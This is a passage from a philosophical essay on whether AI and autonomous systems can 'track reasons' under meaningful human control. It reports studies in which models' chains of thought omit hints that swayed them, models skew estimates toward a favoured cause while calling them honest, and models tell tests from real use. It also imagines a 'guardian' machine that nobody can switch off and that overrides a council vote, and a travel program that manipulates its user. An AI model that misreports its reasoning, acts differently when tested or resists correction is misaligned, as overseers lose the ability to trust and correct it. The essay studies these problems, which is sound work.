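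There are three ways a system can match a reason without tracking it. The system may follow a proxy, a feature that usually goes together with the reason. Someone may redescribe whatever the system does as following some person's reason. Or the system may state reasons that did not cause its output.

### The classifier that looked at snow

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main illustration of the danger of proxies is a classifier for wolves and huskies. In their version, a program learned to tell the two animals apart in photographs and "unfailingly" classified new ones, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. They conclude that a classifier tracks the difference between the animals only if it would also classify them correctly in a great variety of other situations, including against both snow and green vegetation.

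The real classifier made mistakes. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained it badly to find out whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

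They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the program had misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the program and how they thought it worked. Afterwards they saw the same photographs again, with an explanation showing which parts of each image had most influenced the prediction.

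Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no control group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time. But more than a third of these trained observers had initially trusted the classifier even though they had seen both of the errors that pointed to snow.

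The same paper describes a failure that the researchers did not create deliberately. A classifier trained to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity got 94.0% right on posts held back for testing, but only 57.3% right on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would have scored about 50%. The posts contained clues, such as header information and authors' names, that are useless elsewhere. When the researchers removed many of these clues by hand, the score on the posts fell to 88.6%, but the score on the web pages rose to 69.0%. Someone choosing between the two classifiers by their scores on the posts would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

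### A car that follows a tag

Suppose a car should slow down when children are near, but it actually follows a school-zone tag on its digital map, which is on only at certain times. The car makes a thousand trips on route A in term time and a thousand on route B in the holidays. Children are near on 100 of the trips on each route.

| | Route A, term time | Route B, holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Children near, tag on: car slows | 95 | 10 |
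| Children near, tag off: car does not slow | 5 | 90 |
| No children, tag on: car slows | 5 | 0 |
| No children, tag off: car does not slow | 895 | 900 |
| Car acts rightly, all trips | 99% | 91% |
| Car slows when children are near | 95% | 10% |

A score of 91% is only one point better than a car would get on either route if it never slowed for anybody, because most trips involve no children. Counting all trips together gives the car credit for the 900 on which it had no need to slow. An inspector should measure separately how often the car slows when children are near and how often it keeps its speed when they are not.

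Even these separate figures would not be enough to identify the fault on route A, because a car with a real child detector might also miss five children in a hundred, in fog or at dusk. The evidence comes from the ten trips on which there is a tag without a child or a child without a tag. On all ten, the car responds according to the tag. Route B has 90 such trips, and the car does the same on all of them. The car works the same way on both routes, but route A offers few chances to see that it is relying on the tag.

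A defender of the tracking condition could say that a proxy is harmless if people know about it, like the error in the cockpit gauge. A driver who knows that her car follows the tag can brake for children herself in August, and she and the car together may then respond to the children very well. This reply is fair when the driver is attentive, but it fails when the car has no driver or the driver believes the brochure.

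### Putting Nozick's conditionals to work

The 2018 account has a tool for exposing proxies, namely Nozick's conditions on what would be the case if things were different. Applied to the car, the two that matter are these:

- If no children were near, the car would not slow.
- If children were near, the car would slow.

On an ordinary school morning on route A, children are near, the tag is on and the car slows. If the school had been away on a trip that day, the tag would still have been on, because it follows the timetable, and the car would have slowed with no children near. If the children had been walking there on a Saturday, the tag would have been off and the car would not have slowed. The car therefore fails both conditions, although it did the right thing that morning and does so on 99% of trips.

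A car with a working camera would do better because the children produce the image it responds to, so the image changes if they leave. The school timetable causes both the tag and the children's presence, so one can change while the other stays the same.

These verdicts, however, depend on which situations we consider. Nozick's conditionals are usually understood to concern the situations closest to the actual one. The closest situation without children may be a day when the school was shut and an official had turned off the tag, rather than the day of the seaside trip. The closest alternative with children may be one in which they come by five minutes later, with the tag still on. If so, the car passes. The requirement that a classifier be right in a great variety of possible worlds is much wider and has no obvious limit. If it covered worlds in which children are dressed as snowmen, every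 car would fail, and so would most human drivers.

The situations that count should be limited to those in which people will use the system and those in which it could easily end up. Holidays come every year, so a company that sells cars to the public can't dismiss them as remote possibilities. A written boundary on a system's use, like the moral operational design domain, can list such situations in advance. Tracking then becomes relative to a domain, which is not in itself a problem. A mercury thermometer tracks the temperature of a living room even though it would be useless at minus fifty, where mercury is frozen.

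The second difficulty concerns what must stay the same while the situation changes. Nozick's example is a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill, he would have stayed away, and the family would have told her that he was well to spare her worry. She would have believed them, so her belief seems to fail the test. Yet she surely knows that he is well, because she is looking at him. Nozick therefore restricted the test to what she would believe if she used the same *method*, in her case looking.

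But a method has no single correct description. If the car's method is "follow the tag", the holidays count against it, but if it is "follow the tag on school mornings", the holidays involve a different method and do not count. The description can also be widened. Suppose a warden watches the road and switches the tag on whenever she sees a child. If the method includes the warden, the car tracks children rather well. Philosophers who define knowledge by the reliability of methods face the same difficulty, which they call the *generality problem*. Fischer and Ravizza had similar trouble counting the agoraphobic man's mechanisms.

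This problem is easier to contain for a machine than for a mind. An inspector can insist on testing the whole system that people will put on the road, including its software, its map data and any warden who comes with it, and can keep to that description whether the results are good or bad. The manufacturer may not switch from a broad description of the method when claiming successes to a narrow one when disowning failures.

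One more difficulty is peculiar to reasons. Although we can imagine a road without children, it is hard to imagine a world in which running over children did not matter. If basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, there is no possible situation in which they differ and we could check whether the car behaves differently too. Nozick recognized the same problem with mathematical truths, for which his third condition rules nothing out. The conditionals can therefore test whether a car responds to the facts that give people reasons, but they cannot test whether it also responds to what makes those facts *matter*. We can judge that only indirectly, by how well the car handles new kinds of case.

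### Reasons found afterwards

Suppose the car passes a group of children at full speed on route B. Its maker might point out that the passenger was late for work, that the town wanted traffic to flow during the holidays, and that drivers dislike it when the car in front brakes. Real people have these reasons, and the car's behaviour suited all of them. If the car had slowed, the maker could have cited the children instead. With legislators, designers, owners and passengers all in the chain, somebody's reasons nearly always favour what happened, so a matching reason can be found even for a system that tracks none.

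Fixing in advance whose reasons count would not be enough, because one person usually has several reasons. Davidson argued that a person's reason must cause the action as well as make sense of it, and the same applies here. Redescribing the car's behaviour makes sense of it but leaves out the cause.

Nozick's conditionals can also be applied to the person's reason, in place of the children. If the passenger had been in no hurry, the car still would not have slowed, because the tag was off, so it was not tracking her hurry. If the town had wanted slow traffic in the holidays, the car quite possibly would have slowed, because the town would have had the tag switched on. In that case the redescription is partly true, and the car does track the town's decision about the tag.

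Tracking a decision is still different from tracking the reason for it. The town was supposed to set the hours with the children in mind, but it overlooked the holidays. On route B, then, the car followed the town's decision, but that decision failed to track the children. An inspector who understood this would send the complaint to the town hall.

Past behaviour is easy to redescribe because any finite record fits many reasons. "It slows for children" fits 99% of the trips on route A, "it slows when the tag is on" fits all of them, and someone determined could no doubt find a third description that fits just as well. The descriptions predict different behaviour on the next trip where the tag is on without children present, or children are present without the tag on. Anyone who says a system follows a reason should therefore be willing to name the reason before that trip, and to withdraw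 the claim if the car doesn't behave as that reason predicts.

### Reasons that a model states

Unlike a car that follows a tag, a language model can give reasons for almost any output. Reasoning models also write out a *chain of thought*, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer. If these texts were accurate, an inspector could read them to learn how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such a text *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

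*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning more precisely, as reasoning in which whatever in the question affects the answer does so through the written steps. If part of the question affects the answer directly, it bypasses those steps. One sign of this is that researchers can alter the steps without changing the answer, which suggests that the text was a justification made up to fit the answer.

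Researchers usually look for shortcuts by planting a hint. In a well-known study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

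Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which made 41,832 runs. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. One claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that someone had obtained the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The hint acknowledged least often (35.5%) claimed that the model had given the same answer before.

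The exact percentages deserve little weight. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier one, and Young suggests this may be partly due to more explicit hints and a broader standard of acknowledgement. Classifying the same cases another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, the part most users read.

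For the question of tracking, the hint is a proxy, like the snow. The experiments prove that a model's stated reasons can omit something that changed its answer, but not that the stated reasons had no influence. Following a hint can also be reasonable, since a professor's opinion is some evidence. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the hint. An inspector who suspects a proxy but doesn't know which one will get less help from stated reasons that may omit it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no hints added, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

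### Giraffes and good causes

Omitting an influence is different from denying it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that he had a bet with a friend. They would give money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, its estimates should have favored the good cause about half the time.

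Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favoured the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one run, where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate fell from 54 million to 48, then 41, and finally 36 million as it reasoned. Its summarised chain of thought repeatedly described the estimate as honest and unaffected by the bet. A Qwen model's reasoning, by contrast, openly included the aim of reaching an estimate that favoured the good cause.

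This is a conditional test in Nozick's style. The number of giraffe spots is the same whichever way the bet goes, so an estimate that tracked it would not change. The user's reason for asking was to get an accurate number, but the models' output varied with a decent moral consideration. A system can therefore respond to a good reason that should not affect its answer. Betley and colleagues concede that the bet is artificial, and because they compare whole sets of answers, they can't tell whether any single answer was biased. But an inspector would learn very little from a weapon or a hiring program whose written reasons were as reassuring as the giraffe estimates.

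### Do the stated reasons do any work?

Models may still omit some influences while the reasons they do state have a real effect. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests this with cases where a model rejects an option because its description lacks some fact. Rastogi supplies the fact and asks again. In one case, a model had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the description did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its answer.

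Over 387 such cases with three small models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two had an effect, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often. But the difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or when there were six options instead of four. The clearest result was that the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the description the model had criticised than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. Some of the apparent response to a reason was therefore a response to any added text in the criticised description.

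Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more encouraging. Their idea is that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next, which is also the remedy for redescription. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and then asked a second model to predict the first one's answer to a slightly different question, once with and once without its explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

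(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation would have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, this share ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to carry some information that an outsider lacks.

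Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was reasonable, and no one who saw only the first answer could have known that the choice depended on something else.

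Mayne and colleagues also had to decide how much the second question should differ from the first. If it differs too little, it tests only one consideration at a time. If it differs too much, a wrong prediction may reflect ignorance of what the model knows about the world rather than a bad explanation. They used real cases that differed in at most two features, which was a reasonable judgment call. There is also no independent standard for checking such measures. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that researchers use the existing measures as proxies for faithfulness because they lack access to a model's true reasoning.

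A faithful explanation would not be enough for tracking. A car that displayed the message "slowing because the school-zone tag is on" would explain itself faithfully but still fail to slow for 90 of the 100 children on route B. A car could also track the reason, slowing for every child, but explain itself badly. An inspector can use a faithful explanation as a clue to which features to vary.

### When the test itself is the tag

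An inspector who varies those features relies on the system behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced the exhaust gases only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might come to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

Many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Because the researchers asked the question outright, their results don't show whether models consider it when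 nobody asks, or act on the answer.

An inspector also cannot rely on a model's responses to show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a pattern in the internal activity of six models that separated test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test questions contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. Test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style, so the internal pattern may reflect only that difference, just as the husky classifier relied on snow.

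Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which it had at most small effects on their answers. Where researchers have more directly altered models' awareness of being tested, the effects have differed between models in size and even in direction.

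A system can recognise a test and still track reasons. A good soldier can tell an exercise from a battle and spares civilians in both. Tracking fails only if the good behaviour depends on the test. The test then has the same role as the school-zone tag, as if every trial took place on route A. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) includes a proof that average test scores alone cannot show how much behaviour in use differs from behaviour in tests. It recommends keeping the tests but narrowing the claims based on them.

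The tracking condition requires that a system's responsiveness to reasons be demonstrable, but a good test record supports a claim about real use only when combined with other evidence. This could come from tests that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary work, from examining its internal workings, or from records of its use. Records of use are the most direct evidence, but for a weapon they become available only after the attacks.

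## Can a system track human reasons while no human controls it?

An inspector could know that a system tracked the relevant human reasons in every situation it was likely to encounter, and still not know whether any human controlled it. The philosopher Scott Robbins raised this possibility in 2023, while discussing what each word in "meaningful human control" could mean.

"Human" in "meaningful human control" can refer to who is in control or to a style of control. Chess commentators have style in mind when they set aside a strong move because only a computer would play it. A machine could exercise control in a human style, just as it could play chess like a grandmaster. Robbins thinks that the tracking condition requires this sort of control. The system must decide as a human would, in that it responds to human moral reasons, but no human has to take part in the particular decision. He doubts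 that such control is possible or desirable, but he mainly asks that people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" say whether they mean to allow it.

Robbins's reading is not quite fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who never ask a machine to reason as humans do. They also accept that a system can be under control when no human takes part in a particular decision, because someone may have settled the matter earlier. But Robbins has noticed that the word "human" describes the control in "meaningful human control" and only the reasons in the tracking condition. The condition does not mention a human who does anything.

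To see whether this matters, we need cases in which a system's behaviour agrees with human reasons because of something other than human control. As a rough test for now, someone controls a system if her decision that it should behave differently would make it do so.

### Four kinds of agreement

A keeper's job is to open a sluice gate when the river threatens a village. A fault has disconnected the button on his desk, and the gate now opens and shuts at random. For a week, it happens to open whenever he presses the button. He is not in control, and the gate does not meet the tracking condition either, since it would have opened even if he had wanted it shut. Nozick's conditionals correctly rule out this kind of luck.

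Luck can also affect how the gate comes to be wired. Suppose the fault crossed two wires, so that the gate now follows a gauge upstream. It opens whenever the village is in danger and would stay shut otherwise. The wiring is a coincidence, but the gate now opens at the right times because it follows the gauge. It tracks the danger to the village, which is the reason for opening it, although the keeper's button still doesn't work. If he finds out about the new wiring, he can predict the gate and plan around it, as sailors do with the tides, but he does not control it unless he can also tamper with the gauge.

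A person's intentions and a machine's behaviour can also agree because they have a common cause. A woman sits at the wheel of a car whose pedals and steering wheel are disconnected. She learned to drive from the national highway code, and the manufacturer based the car's software on the same code. When she means to stop at a crossing, the car stops. Across many countries, drivers' intentions and cars' behaviour would vary together almost perfectly, because both follow the national code.

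Whether this car tracks her reasons depends on how we imagine them being different. If she meant to drive through the crossing because the code had always allowed it, the car would drive through too. If she had simply changed her mind that morning, the car would still stop. Barometers raise the same problem. Low pressure both makes the barometer fall and brings the storm, so it can seem that there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen. The philosopher David Lewis thought that we should normally hold the earlier cause fixed when we judge such conditionals. If we follow him, the car does not track her intentions. But the 2018 paper also describes tracking simply as covariation, and the car's behavior covaries a good deal with her intentions.

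The driver has no control over the car, but someone else may. If the legislature can change the law and the manufacturer must then send out new software, the legislators control the car to some extent. If nobody can update the software, the legislators no longer influence the car, though they once did.

Now imagine a machine, the guardian, that runs an island's power supply. Its engineers set out to make it do whatever there was most moral reason to do, and they succeeded. It cuts power to the swimming pool when the hospital runs short, and it would act differently if the facts were different. It usually does what the islanders ask, because people's wanting something is often a reason to let them have it. But nobody can switch it off or change its aims. When the council votes to divert the hospital's power to a festival, the guardian keeps supplying the hospital.

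If the tracking condition concerns normative reasons, the guardian meets it as well as anything could. Yet the islanders do not control their power supply, because they cannot make the guardian do wrong. Being in control of something normally includes being able to use it badly, as the commander does when she launches her unlawful attack.

In the last case, a program plans a man's holidays. It always books what he asks for, and would book Norway if he asked for it today. But its developers trained it to fill the hotels of one resort. For a year it has chosen which photographs, reviews and price alerts he sees, and now the resort is the only place he wants to go. At the moment of booking, the program tracks his motivating reasons perfectly. Over the year, however, his wishes have changed to fit what the program was trained to do, and if the developers had chosen a different resort, he would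 want to go there instead.

The developers may control where he goes, but he hardly does. If training had accidentally made the program favour the resort, perhaps nobody would. On the normative reading, the program fails the tracking condition if the resort is a poor choice for him, but it might pass if it had used the same methods to steer him towards holidays that were good for his health. Influence does not always take control away. A friend who tells him that the resort's beach has closed also changes what he wants, but she gives him a reason that he can check and reject.

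### A dilemma for the tracking condition

The guardian presents defenders of the condition with a dilemma:

1. The reasons that a system must track are either normative or motivating.
2. If they are normative, the guardian tracks them although no human controls it.
3. If they are motivating, the guardian fails, as it should, but the condition loses the support of theories that base responsibility on responsiveness to good reasons.
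4. So the condition either lets in a machine that nobody controls or loses its connection with responsibility.

Nobody seems to have published the dilemma in this form. It is an inference from the case of the guardian and from Veluwenkamp's argument for the normative reading. Baum and colleagues raise the related question of which reasons an AI agent must track, and on whose authority. But their AI agent has a user who can revise its instructions, whereas nobody can revise the guardian's.

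Veluwenkamp's argument also shows another problem with the motivating reading. He points out that manipulated people still have beliefs and desires that cause them to act. The manipulation only makes these unreliable, so that good reasons to do something else have no effect. The man with the travel program fits this description. A condition that concerned only his motivating reasons would exclude the guardian and admit the program that had manipulated him.

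Reasons internalism, the view that a person's reasons depend on her motivations, does not clearly avoid the choice. It implies that the guardian would have to serve what the islanders want, but internalists usually correct for false beliefs. Suppose the islanders voted for the festival because they thought the hospital had its own generator, and the guardian's records show that it does not. The guardian would then serve their desire to keep the patients alive by overriding their decision, and they would have no more control than before.

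A more promising response is to require a system to do what people want, but only within limits set by good reasons. The guardian fails this test if it gives the council no real say, and the commander's weapon fails because its attack is outside the limits. This requirement seems close to what many people want from a machine. It still needs a rule for cases in which the two kinds of reason conflict, such as the vote on the festival, and someone has to be able to choose and revise that rule. If nobody can, the islanders still don't control the guardian, even if it defers to them more in small matters.

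### Does the tracing condition supply the human?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require more than tracking for meaningful human control. They hold that a system's behaviour must also be traceable to a human who understands it, however intelligent and responsive to reasons the system may be. They compare a system that fails this condition to a brainwashed person. A guardian that nobody understood would therefore fail their test. The dilemma also does not refute the claim that tracking is necessary, because a system can meet one necessary condition for control without being under control.

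The reply is correct, but it works only if the tracing condition requires someone to have control. Suppose that one of the guardian's engineers, Hanna, is still alive. She understands what the machine can do and how it affects the island. She also knows that the islanders may blame her for those effects, and thinks they would be right to. She satisfies both parts of the tracing condition, because they concern what a person understands, but like the council, she cannot alter the guardian.

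Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven may have meant to require more. Elsewhere in the paper they write that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes. Hanna is not capable of this, so she would not meet the requirement. But their definition doesn't mention this capability, and it should if the capability is what puts a human in control.

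They could also say that Hanna's responsibility traces back to the day she made the guardian unalterable. They discuss a similar case about pilots whose aircraft swerve automatically to avoid collisions. A pilot should check in advance, or have others check, that such a system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and the system later stops him from doing it, he may be responsible for the crash. Hanna may likewise be responsible for whatever the guardian does. However, people can be responsible for losing control of something. The drunk driver is to blame for his crash, but he did not have the car under control when it happened.

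### Deciding in advance

Defenders can answer that Hanna exercised her control when she designed the machine. People do control many things in advance. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes a hypothetical arrow with stabilisers that return it to a trajectory someone has programmed. According to the paper, no human controls the arrow in flight, but it still acts in accordance with human intent. That may be enough control for some purposes.

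Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a weapon by setting limits beforehand, even if no human can guide or stop it after launch. Some limits are physical. For example, a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others concern the time and place of use. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars by radar, sound and vibration, but not from tractors. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. She can also load a list of markings that the weapon must never attack. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. On Wood's view, meaningful control requires humans only in the policy loop.

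Wood calls a machine *will-extending* if its user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to limit it accordingly. The user can then control it without being present. A *will-offloading* system leads people to hand over their judgment. Wood's main example of this is software that recommends targets. An officer who approves whatever it recommends controls very little, even though he is present and makes the final decision every time.

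Wood also objects to the tracking condition by arguing that people can control things that track no moral reasons. In one of Wood's examples, an office thermostat learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating to suit. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, even though a visiting colleague has an illness that makes cold rooms dangerous for him. The thermostat has missed an important moral reason, but Wood thinks that it was under control all along and that its owner was merely forgetful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the thermostat tracked the reasons its owner had given it, as the commander's weapon did. But that reply works only if the relevant reasons are the owner's motivating ones. On the normative reading, the thermostat is under control without tracking the relevant reasons, which is the reverse of the guardian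 case.

Other writers on weapons set different limits. *Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests thinking in terms of command, which can preserve responsibility without constant direct control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) is stricter. It lets machines carry out moral decisions that humans have already made, but rules out autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of such a decision. The guardian would certainly fail that test, and Wood's anti-tank weapon might well fail it too, since it selects the particular vehicles.

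Wood's account can handle Hanna's case, even though she decided what the guardian was for. Its aim was to do whatever was right, and she could not foresee what that would involve in twenty years' time. By Wood's own distinction, she offloaded her will to the machine. She left it nearly all the decisions, whereas a person who tells a weapon to destroy tanks in a certain valley tonight has made a decision that the weapon carries out.

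### Delegation and recall

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci defends the idea that people gain control by handing some of it over. In *The Control Paradox* (2020), he observes that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that it will take control away from them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, illustrate the idea with a shepherd who uses a dog to move his flock. He cannot direct each sheep, but he controls where the flock goes, and he would probably do worse if he tried to steer every sheep himself.

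According to The Living Library, Di Nucci extends the idea to politics, where voters delegate power to representatives in order to be better governed. Voters can remove a representative at the next election, just as the shepherd can call off his dog. An official whom nobody could remove would not be the voters' delegate, even if he voted as they would have wished on every bill. The guardian on the island resembles such an official, which helps to explain what is wrong there.

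Delegating to a machine also requires more explicit instructions than delegating to a person. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he does not. An AI agent has not absorbed the unwritten rules of a profession, and a conversation may not change how it behaves, so its user must write down much that would normally go without saying. Baum and colleagues draw on Thomas Sheridan, who lists five tasks in supervising an automated process: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Automation makes monitoring harder, so most of the supervisor's work moves to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Learning matters here because it lets her change the instructions before the next round. Hanna planned and taught, but she cannot act on what she has learned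 since.

Control should not require that someone can redirect a system at every moment. Nobody can call back a thrown grenade, yet Wood reasonably counts it as under the thrower's control. The thrower's aims are unlikely to change in the few seconds before it explodes, whereas the islanders' aims will certainly change over twenty years. How long a system may run without anyone being able to redirect it should depend on how soon people might have reason to change their minds. Wood's narrow limits on time and place keep that period short, because somebody has to decide again after each mission. Wood also excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, since their users could no longer rely on the limits they had set.

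### Is a programmed weapon only an instrument?

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, doubt that decisions made in advance can do this much. They are responding to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that an autonomous weapon merely carries out human intentions because humans determine which kinds of people and objects it will attack, though he admits that nobody can know the exact targets beforehand. Schwarz and Renic ask whether programming such a weapon is the same as deciding, in the moment, to kill someone, and whether it involves enough of the human judgment that killing requires.

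Heller points to older practices that also separate the decision from its effect. The CAPTOR sea mine released a torpedo when it detected a submarine, and soldiers sometimes fire at a suspected enemy position without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that the weapons critics worry about use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of features. They add that a soldier who fires at such a position still understands what it means to kill a human being.

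Their point about broad target descriptions is good, and Wood could accept much of it. "Submarines in this strait" leaves the machine little to settle, but "people who behave like fighters" leaves it a great deal. The point about understanding is less decisive, since the commander who launches an autonomous weapon also understands what killing means. But she doesn't know the particular person and situation. She has decided about a kind of case, and the particular case may contain something she would have thought decisive, such as a man trying to surrender in a way her instructions did not cover. A soldier on the spot could notice this and hold his fire.

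That is a real loss, but having a person approve each target does not always prevent it. Schwarz and Renic describe targeting systems in which people approve as many as 80 targets an hour. Someone with 45 seconds for each target is also unlikely to notice the attempted surrender. A commander who spent a day deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon may have had more control over who died than the person who approved the targets, if her description was narrow and the situation stayed as she expected. When the description is broad or the situation changes quickly, Schwarz and Renic are right that the weapon is more than an instrument of her intentions.

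### What covariation leaves out

The tracking account's lack of focus on who causes what is partly deliberate. *Human-controllable AI* contrasts the account with classical control theory, in which engineers study the causal links from a controller to the thing it controls. Meaningful human control prioritises a more abstract agreement between a system's behaviour and the controller's reasons and goals. But the paper adds that the behaviour must stem from human intervention, which is again a causal requirement.

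For a person to control a system, its behaviour has to depend on her decisions, rather than her decisions on the system. We can test this by imagining that her decision changes while the facts, the laws and everyone else's wishes stay the same. If the system's behaviour changes as a result, it depends on her. The car with the disconnected pedals and the crossed wires at the sluice both fail this test. The guardian fails it whenever the person's decision is not enough to change what it would be right to do. The travel program passes on the day of the booking, so we also have to run the test in reverse, by changing the program's aim and seeing whether the man's wishes change over the year. They would, which shows that to a large extent his wishes depend on the program.

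A system can depend on a human, rather than the reverse, and still not be under that human's control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues repeat the comparison with a thermometer, whose mercury depends on the temperature of the room. The room does not control the thermometer, because it has no aims that the mercury could serve. Likewise, a mosquito finds a sleeping woman by her breath and changes course when she turns over, but she has no control over it. A weapon that fired whenever its commander's pulse rose would also depend on the commander, but she could not use it to carry out her decisions.

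Chin and colleagues supply what is missing by defining control in terms of goals. On their account, to be in control is to be able to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They call whoever sets the goals an *entity*, which may be a person, a company or a whole country, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a *system*. Control then has four requirements:

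- The entity can set goals and change them later.
- The system can sense what is happening, decide what to do and act, over and over again.
- The system has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, as a heater must have enough power for a blizzard.
- The goals of the system's parts fit the goals of the whole.

This definition gives sensible results in these cases. Success by chance does not count, so the keeper does not control the random gate. An outcome that would happen even if nobody did anything does not count either, so humanity does not control the sunrise. For the islanders, the hospital's power supply is rather like the sunrise, since it stays on whatever they decide. They also cannot change the guardian's goals, so they fail the first requirement for the power supply.

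A machine that detects relevant changes and adjusts to them is good at achieving goals, which covers most of the definition's last three requirements. But the tracking condition does not include the first requirement, that a human be able to set and change the goals. Adding this requirement would exclude the guardian whichever kind of reason is tracked, so the condition's defenders would no longer need the motivating reading to exclude it.

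The travel program is a harder case for Chin and colleagues, because the man sets a goal and achieves it. They discuss a similar phenomenon, *goal shift*, using the example of a person who watches extreme videos, gradually becomes radicalised and leaves his job to join an extremist group. They treat such a shift as a failure when the new goals are unattainable or threaten more important ones. But a week at the resort may be attainable and do the man no harm. The problem is that he did not really set the goal himself. Fischer and Ravizza required that a mechanism be the agent's own in order to handle cases like this. One of the program's developers could satisfy the tracing condition, which does not require that the user's wishes still be his own.

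Chin and colleagues leave it to each context to determine what counts as "reliably", so their definition still needs a threshold. Unlike the tracking condition, it concerns whether people can achieve what they care about, which Chin and colleagues explicitly say need not involve controlling AI systems. An islander who no longer worries about power cuts may have more control over her own life than before the guardian arrived, even though she has less control over how the island shares out its electricity. Chin and colleagues can accept both claims because they hold that control always belongs to somebody in particular and exists at a particular level.

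The power to change a machine's goals can likewise exist at one level and not at another. A passenger should not be able to make a car drive over his neighbour's flowers, but a legislature should be able to change the rules that stop him. Suppose the islanders' engineers found a way to let a two-thirds majority change the guardian's aims after a thirty-day delay. The islanders would then control the policy, though not what happened on a given night. The patients would be less safe, because two thirds of the islanders might vote for the festival. But if they did, and patients died, the islanders who voted for it would be responsible, whereas under the old arrangement Hanna was the only person who might have been responsible.

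## Should the condition ask for acceptable risk instead of response to reasons?

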